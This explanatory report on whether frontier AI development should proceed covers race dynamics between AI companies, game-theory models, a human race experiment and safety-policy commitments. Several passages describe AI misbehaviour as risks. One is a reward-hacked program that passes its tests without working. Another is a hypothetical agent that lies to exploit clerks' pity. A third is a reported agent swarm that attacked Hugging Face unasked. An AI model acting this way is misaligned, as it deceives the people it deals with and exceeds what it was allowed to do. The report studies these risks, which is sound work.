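# Should AI development proceed? Competitive pressure and the risk of an intelligence without social restraints

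## What does it mean to ask whether AI development should proceed?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work to surpass them. A handful of companies lead that work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Elon Musk's xAI. They compete for customers, investors and researchers, and governments increasingly treat AI development as a contest between nations.

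In 2026 many people inside frontier AI companies began to say publicly that the work was going too fast. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 of these companies' employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, did not agree with him.

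This debate involves two worries. The first is that companies in a race may build AI systems before they understand them, because a company that slows down to study its systems falls behind. The second is that an AI system could become more capable than people without having the social restraints that help keep most people from harming their neighbours, even when they could get away with it. These restraints include empathy, guilt, the wish to keep a good reputation and the fear of punishment.

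Each worry makes the other worse. If restraint came free with intelligence, so that any system clever enough to be dangerous was also decent, a race would do much less harm. If developers had to put the restraint in themselves but nobody was in a hurry, they could take as long as the job required. The dangerous case is the one in which restraint takes time to build and competition takes the time away. (People could also misuse a perfectly obedient system, or lose their jobs to it. Those risks bear on the question too, but they do not depend on what the system itself lacks.)

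### How capable frontier systems are in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major encryption standards. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* discusses this alongside Anthropic's October announcement that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds.

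The best evidence on the speed of AI development comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. On 5 November it estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by a composite index of benchmark tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration and attributed most of it to researchers' use of AI.

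The number is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

AI that helps build better AI could lead to recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor. Anthropic wrote that the field had not reached that point, and METR found that in October its researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. OpenAI's latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is nonetheless a step in that direction. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra is the company's first released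 model to reach the "High" threshold for self-improvement on its own risk scale.

The same systems can perform poorly at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of Epoch's own capability index. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter research tasks than the well-known benchmark charts would predict. So progress is fast, and probably faster than a year ago, on problems where a machine can check the answer, but it is unclear how much of that progress carries over to messier work.

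### The four options

"Should AI development proceed?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but at least four policies hide in it.

Developers could *continue at full speed*. Work would stop only if a company decided to stop it, and everyone else would trust the companies to slow down when they saw danger.

They could *pace* the work. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this most exactly, as controlling when developers, in one country or across the world, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. Training continues and new models still appear, but later than they otherwise would. On a small scale, Anthropic did this when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve security and alignment, while smaller research projects inside the company continued. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage in building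 a language model, and it gives the model its basic abilities, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains.

A *pause* is a temporary halt to some or all frontier training. OpenAI did this on its own in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the halt had "a real competitive cost". Existing models could stay in use during a pause, although many people imagine that it would mean switching off ChatGPT. Rodriguez (2026), in an explainer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as before. Businesses could still find new uses for these models, and scientists could still study them.

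Finally, a government could *prohibit* systems above some level of capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. A prohibition would affect existing products only if its limit were set below the capability of today's models. It would then take products off the market, which none of the other options does.

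| Option | What it stops | What keeps running | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Only what a company chooses to stop | Everything | Does not apply |
| Pace | Early arrival of the next capability level | Existing products, research, slower frontier training | When safety work no longer needs the extra time |
| Pause | Some or all frontier training | Existing products, and research on them | At a set date, or when developers meet a condition |
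| Prohibition | Any system above the line | Everything below the line | Only if lawmakers change the law |

These categories overlap somewhat. OpenAI now proposes limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people. This resembles a prohibition, but the limits would move as safety techniques improve, which resembles pacing. Whether development has paused also depends on whose work is meant, since one company can stop training for a month while its rivals continue to advance the frontier.

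Loose wording makes people seem to disagree, or to contradict themselves, when they do not. UA.News called Anthropic's delay a "six-week pause", but the essay that announced it, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei also wants the US government to have the power to halt work on a model that fails to meet safety requirements. These positions are consistent because he favours pacing in general, opposes a general pause, and wants a halt available for particular cases.

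A developer can slow or pause its work alone or under a common rule, meaning a limit that binds every developer. Two ideas from economics explain why the difference matters.

### Externalities and equilibria

An externality is a harm or benefit that someone's decision causes for other people. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, while the town downstream suffers the pollution. If one developer's speed makes a catastrophe more likely, most of the victims would be people with no stake in the company. This risk to others is the hazard externality, and a company that considers only its own gains and losses will ignore it.

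An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. It need not be good. In an example with invented numbers, two companies, A and B, must each choose to race, developing as fast as possible because the other might get ahead, or to pace. The market is worth 12 units. Companies that move at the same speed split it evenly, but a company that races alone takes 10 and leaves its rival 2. Each company that races also adds to the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. This added risk gives A and B an expected loss, its probability multiplied by the damage, of 2 units each.

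| A's payoff, B's payoff | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A earns 6 by pacing and 10 − 2 = 8 by racing. If B races, A earns 2 − 2 = 0 by pacing and 6 − 4 = 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In equilibrium, both race and each earns 2, though each would earn 6 if both paced. Mutual pacing is not an equilibrium because either company could gain 2 units by switching to racing.

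Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks the companies see their own position this way, with neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanting to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial".

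The result depends on the numbers. Suppose the added risk from one company's racing causes a loss of *r* units to itself and *r* to its rival. With the same market, a company gains 4 − *r* units by racing instead of pacing, whatever its rival does, so the dilemma holds for any *r* between 0 and 4. A company that believed it would lose more than 4 units from the risk added by its own racing would slow down even if its rival did not. In the table, where *r* is 2, a common rule with a penalty of more than 2 units for racing would also make both companies pace. None of the figures includes the externality, which is the harm to everybody else.

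In the table, the two companies each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers choose repeatedly and can partly observe one another. Formal race models include some of these complications.

### How AI systems learn

Whether an artificial system has anything like social restraints depends partly on how it learned to act. Developers rely mainly on two methods.

*Imitation learning* trains a system to reproduce human behaviour. In pretraining, a language model is given the beginning of a passage that a person wrote and predicts the next word. After "I was so sorry to hear about your", the model might give "car" a high probability when the writer's next word was "mother". The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "mother" more probable there. After a vast number of such corrections, the model can write a passable letter of condolence. It also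 learns to continue threats and swindles, because the training text contains many of them.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by trial and error to score highly on a reward signal. For example, a model might write a program and receive one point for every test the program passes. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in high-scoring attempts. The score doesn't reflect how the model earned it, so a program that solves the problem can receive the same reward as one that passes the tests without solving it.

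Frontier models combine several training methods. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its September 2026 flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Self-taught systems, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, are an extreme case because their abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning or self-play.

Astra is also an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal, while a simple chatbot only answers a question. In demonstrations it formatted a legal contract and booked a tennis court. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. An agent may act before anyone reads what it wrote, whereas bad advice from a chatbot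 does no harm until a person acts on it.

*Alignment* is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The program that tricks its tests is a small failure of alignment, because the developers wanted working software. Alignment differs from social restraint. A system that helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's account is doing what its user intends, but a decent human assistant would refuse.

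### Non-social intelligence

In this report, a non-social intelligence is a capable agent that can model other minds but has no built-in concern for them and does not depend on them.

Modelling a mind means predicting what someone believes, wants and will do next. Concern for that person means giving weight to what happens to them when choosing what to do. These are separate abilities, but they usually develop together in people, so it is easy to take one as a sign of the other. Suppose an agent's job is to obtain refunds, and it has learned from its records that clerks give way when a customer mentions a dying relative. If it models clerks well but has no concern for them, it will mention a dying relative to exploit their pity.

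The agent in that example has no wish to hurt the clerk, and it would tell the truth if that worked better. "Non-social" means that it lacks social restraints, not that it is hostile. Such an agent might be harmless, even very useful, as long as its goal happened to agree with other people's interests. The worry is that when they conflict, the agent has no reason of its own to hold back.

Dependence on other people is a separate restraint. A selfish person still needs customers, friends and a landlord, and so has reasons to behave well without caring about any of them. An agent that needs nobody's goodwill lacks those reasons. Today's systems depend on people, who supply their electricity and can shut them down, so they don't meet this part of the definition.

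AI agents can evidently coordinate closely without showing people outside the group the same regard they show one another, so "non-social" does not mean solitary. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei described the swarm as a fanatically devoted collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success.

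It is an open question whether any existing system is a non-social intelligence in the full sense. Language models learn first from human writing, which is full of apology, loyalty and second thoughts. Some of these tendencies may carry over into how the models act, or the models may only have learned to write as if they had them.

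## Why do AI companies race if racing raises a risk they share?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a study of AI competition, opens with this exchange. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that the heads of all the main AI companies want to "disarm" but cannot do it alone, because competitors would overtake them and their investors would remove them.

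The example of companies A and B assumed that racing brings a gain and adds risk. Three more detailed models show, under certain assumptions about companies, how much safety a company gives up to stay ahead, why it might race towards something it expects to be bad, and how much of its speed comes from the hope of winning. We need experiments and history to tell whether real people and companies behave that way.

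### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

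Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*). Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when

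*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader can afford safety of at most its lead divided by the enmity. If it chose more, the follower would overtake. It has no reason to choose less, since it is going to win anyway and would only make its own AI more dangerous. (If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, and the first AI causes a disaster with probability 80%. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for the follower than losing and getting nothing. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the probability of disaster falls to 60%. The follower then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from staying behind and slightly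 less than 0.2 from overtaking, so it stays behind. Both safety levels match the paper's formula for the leading team.

That formula includes how far ahead the leader is but not how skilled it is, so two brilliant teams that are equally far along are as dangerous as two mediocre ones. This is a concern because the leading US companies are so close together.

More teams raise the risk because they shrink the lead. When *n* teams each draw a capability uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*, the average gap between the best and second-best teams is *µ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

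The effect of information is more surprising. Consider a team that knows nobody's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. For *µ* = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

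| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that cannot see how close the race is doesn't know whether a small cut in safety would win it. A team that learns it is weak has an incentive to cut safety, because the danger of its own AI matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. Two teams that know they are level also know that a small cut would decide the race. Halving the enmity between two fully informed teams also lowers the risk, from 42% to 23%.

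Extra teams make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. Full information can also be safer than private information when skill and enmity are both low. Today's companies are somewhere between private and full information, since they publish test scores for their products but keep their unreleased models private.

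In the model, some team always builds the AI, so stopping is not an option. Every team would rather build it than see a rival do so.

### Racing when the expected result is bad

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) when even winning may not be worthwhile. AGI here means systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which delays arrival but lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. In the model, if more companies share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when someone reaches it.

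In the model, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical threshold. Companies still race above that threshold, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value.

An example with invented numbers shows how racing can be rational. Two equally matched companies are racing, and there is a 20% chance of doom whoever wins. Winning safely is worth 10 units and doom is worth −100 to each company, so the expected value of achieving AGI is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A company that races has an even chance of winning and expects 0.8 × 5 − 20 = −16. A company that drops out while its rival continues expects −20, because it still faces the same risk of doom. Racing is therefore better than dropping out, although both companies would prefer that nobody built AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where Bueno de Mesquita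 and Dziuda work, quotes Dziuda as saying that companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

In this example, a worse catastrophe would not weaken the incentive to race. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, racing would yield −196 and dropping out −200, still a difference of 4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of AI deployment. The loss from the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone because it enters every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision.

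But the risk cancels out only if dropping out leaves it unchanged. Suppose the remaining company, with no competitor behind it, could take more care, and the chance of doom fell from 20% to 15%. Dropping out would then bring −15, which is better than the −16 from staying in the race, and a larger catastrophe would strengthen the case for leaving. The decision therefore depends largely on whether a company believes its own restraint would reduce the risk. An executive who is sure that somebody else will build the system anyway can see no reason to stop, even if the system terrifies them.

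This also explains how someone can warn about AI, invest billions in it and ask for regulation, all sincerely. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support common rules because such rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. (A company could also want rules that hurt its smaller rivals. The model does not show which motive is at work in any given case.)

Limits on computing power always delay AGI in this model, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. When there are few companies, extra resources can lower the risk of doom because each company can do safety work alongside its work on capabilities, but when there are many, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on chips might therefore delay AGI in a market of two or three companies but make it more dangerous when it came, while in a crowded market the same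 limit would both delay AGI and lower the risk. Whether today's industry is above or below the critical number depends partly on how likely doom is, and people disagree widely about that.

For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues don't recommend restrictions alone. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so they have room to work on safety. A cautious public AI project could also help in some circumstances, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to take more care.

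More companies may not mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year before the joint paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, each company decides how tightly to restrict its technology, restrictions have no downside except making the company less competitive, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least restricted system. A company that is stricter than its rivals gives up some chance of winning and makes nobody safer. So all the companies settle on the same level, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict that level can be.

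In that model, two rivals are the worst case, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. The benefit of loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of companies. This is 1/4 for two companies, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four. It falls because one company's small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field. The two papers do agree that a single developer would be more careful than two, so the arrival of the first serious rival is the dangerous step. Polborn also finds that if a technical advantage is decisive enough, every company drops all restraint, even if the prize is tiny compared with the loss.

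### How much of the speed comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing companies develop AI than they would under a common rule. Gan attributes the difference partly to the contest itself, in which arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and partly to the hazard externality, the risk that a company's speed imposes on others. Gan counts only the risk to other AI companies and leaves out the harm to everybody else.

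The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out the stakes of all three.

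Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up with time. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means spending more months with models that are already dangerous. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month the *value of a month*, *V*, and measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard. (A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to about an 11% chance of catastrophe.)

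If all three companies slow down together, one of them still wins the prize, and a month's delay costs them only the value lost by receiving their profits later, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25%. So they should accept the delay whenever *V* is at least 0.25%.

A company acting alone faces a different calculation.

1. Its delay lowers the industry's hazard by only *V*/3, because the other two companies carry on. This protects all three companies' stakes, but it counts only its own.
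2. It loses the same 0.25% from later profits.
3. It also loses ground in the contest. Gan assumes that a month's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by *e*^κ, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and κ is 0.075. Starting from a one-in-three chance, a month is worth about 1.7 percentage points, or 5% of the company's expected prize. The prize makes up half of its expected stake, so it loses 2.5%.

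The company therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, which means that *V* must be about 8.3%. For *N* companies the condition is

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Companies keep cutting their research until the value of another month falls to the threshold. Gan calculates where they stop with both forces present, with each one removed, and under a common rule:

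| | Threshold for *V* (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The share of the extra danger that the contest causes depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The forces multiply each other because a company that counts only a third of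 the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry.

Adding companies makes the race worse in Gan's model, as it does in the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. With four or five companies, the share rises to 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81%. Gan also tries a version in which each new company adds its own full share of hazard. Each company may then do less research as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

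One company's restraint achieves fairly little. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, its rivals cut back only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the risk to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise from one company will lead others to slow down. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize compared with what companies keep if they lose. If the prize is small enough, the rivals speed up.

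Open publication has a much larger effect. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry's frontier, so the company would bear the full hazard its work added. The threshold falls to *r*, the same as under a common rule. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because teams in their model learn how far ahead a rival is, while here they get the rival's discoveries, which removes the lead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign competitors. Gan's model also counts only misalignment as a catastrophe, so it leaves out the harm people might do with the published methods.

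Audits without speed limits, such as those in the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, do not remove the incentive to hurry. Gan tests what would happen if audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The companies respond by putting 75% of their computing power into capability research instead of 50%, and the risk falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. Audits that made safety research more productive would also reduce the risk, but faster racing would cancel between 26% and 34% of the gain in most of the cases Gan tries.

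All these numbers come from a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgments, not measurements. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and picks the value of κ that produces that split. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to behave this way, but it cannot show that the contest is that strong.

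The fit also fails under some assumptions within the range of serious opinion. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the assumed 50% an equilibrium, and the AI Futures Project's median forecasts run from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, a takeoff that short still produces a race, and a faster one. The fit also fails if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. When Gan starts from 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the reduction falls from 65% to 44%, so the hazard externality matters more than the prize.

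The results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not, delay would only prolong the danger, and companies would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The second is that no patients, customers or anyone else would benefit from getting better AI sooner, which is partly why the common rule in the table is close to a standstill. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the lowest risk it reaches is 47%. I put more weight on the direction of Gan's results than on any of the percentages.

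### Safety as a selling point

Companies have commercial reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes the standard economic view that unsafe products lose a company customers, damage its reputation, and expose it to lawsuits and regulation. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) adds that a good safety record probably helps attract talented staff. Some safety work also improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as a safety technique and made AI systems more useful.

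Competition encourages companies to prevent failures that customers notice. A company whose chatbot invents legal cases will lose law firms to a rival whose chatbot doesn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects fierce competition to make companies spend considerably on preventing many types of accident. But a customer can't tell from using a model for a month whether it has a small chance of causing a disaster in two years. The paper argues that companies neglect research on rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

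Drug companies face strong pressure to get to market first, yet they seldom race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who demand extensive tests before a sale, heavy liability, and doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. All of these are much weaker for AI. Some victims of AI are also not customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose likeness appears in sexual images made without their consent. The harm to them does not appear in the company's accounts.

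The models already include the harm a disaster would do to business. A catastrophe leaves every team in the Armstrong model with nothing, and in Gan's it destroys every company's stake. Companies still race because one that holds back gives up all its competitive advantage and prevents only part of the danger, or none of it.

The objection is stronger when a company can take a bad product off the market. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first. A company that releases early gains market share, bears part of any harm, and can withdraw the system if it proves unsafe. At lower levels of risk, competition can push both companies to release too soon. As the risk rises, they may become too cautious, each hoping to learn from the other's release, and at very high risk neither releases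 early. Fear of a costly failure does restrain companies in this model, but they survive the failure and can withdraw the product. They could not recover this way from an irreversible catastrophe.

Customers could still change the race by choosing suppliers partly on safety, which would make a head start worth less. Gan's model represents this as a lower κ. In the model, halving κ cuts the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 8%, lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 29, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

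## Do people and companies take more risk when they compete?

The race models assume that players calculate carefully and act in their own interest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one rival.

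In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine rounds. The player who got furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

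Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Under these rules, a player's expected earnings in a nine-round game would be:

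| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player chooses Unsafe once, rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |

A player can win with one Unsafe round if the rival never responds, and that round adds little risk. But if both players keep choosing Unsafe, they do much worse than two Safe players when the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, and slightly better when it is 10%.

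Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people with a greater general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. Their main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had roughly an even chance of losing everything.

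Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison. However, the researchers added the group after seeing how people had played, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in the regression, which accounts for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

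Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players copied each other. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is borderline (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's opening move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again. The regression explains little of the variation in people's choices, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against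 reading its results as cause and effect.

They also simulated a population in which players tend to imitate strategies that earn more. When payoffs strongly influence imitation, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most successful strategy starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival, and at 90% it starts with Safe and then copies the rival. So a large enough private risk should make people more careful, at least if they learn which strategies earn more. But the participants played only one game each, and their overall rate of Unsafe play was the same at 60% and 90%.

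### From the game to an AI company

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether competition itself makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier contest experiments that provide better evidence. In those experiments, people often took more risk when it could improve their rank, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took most of the prize. The effect varied with the contest's rules and people's results in earlier rounds.

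A reckless winner in this game hurts nobody else, while a catastrophe at an AI company would also hurt its rivals and the public. This difference could increase or reduce risk-taking. A selfish player would take more risk if other people bore part of the harm, as the models of the hazard externality predict. But many people would be more careful with strangers' lives than with their own £2. The experiment doesn't measure either response.

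Players also knew the exact risk they were taking, which no AI company does, and they were anonymous, so they had no reputation to protect. The finding that players copy their rivals is the most likely to carry over to companies, because people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also tend to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Copying can also favour safety, since a player is more likely to choose Safe when a rival has just done so.

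### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies that state which capabilities they consider dangerous and which safeguards those capabilities require. Both have made their promises partly conditional on what their rivals do.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to cover the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". If that happens, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the rival's.

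These are serious conditions, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at the highest level, Critical. That gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its next model might reach the Critical level for hacking and began rewriting the framework.

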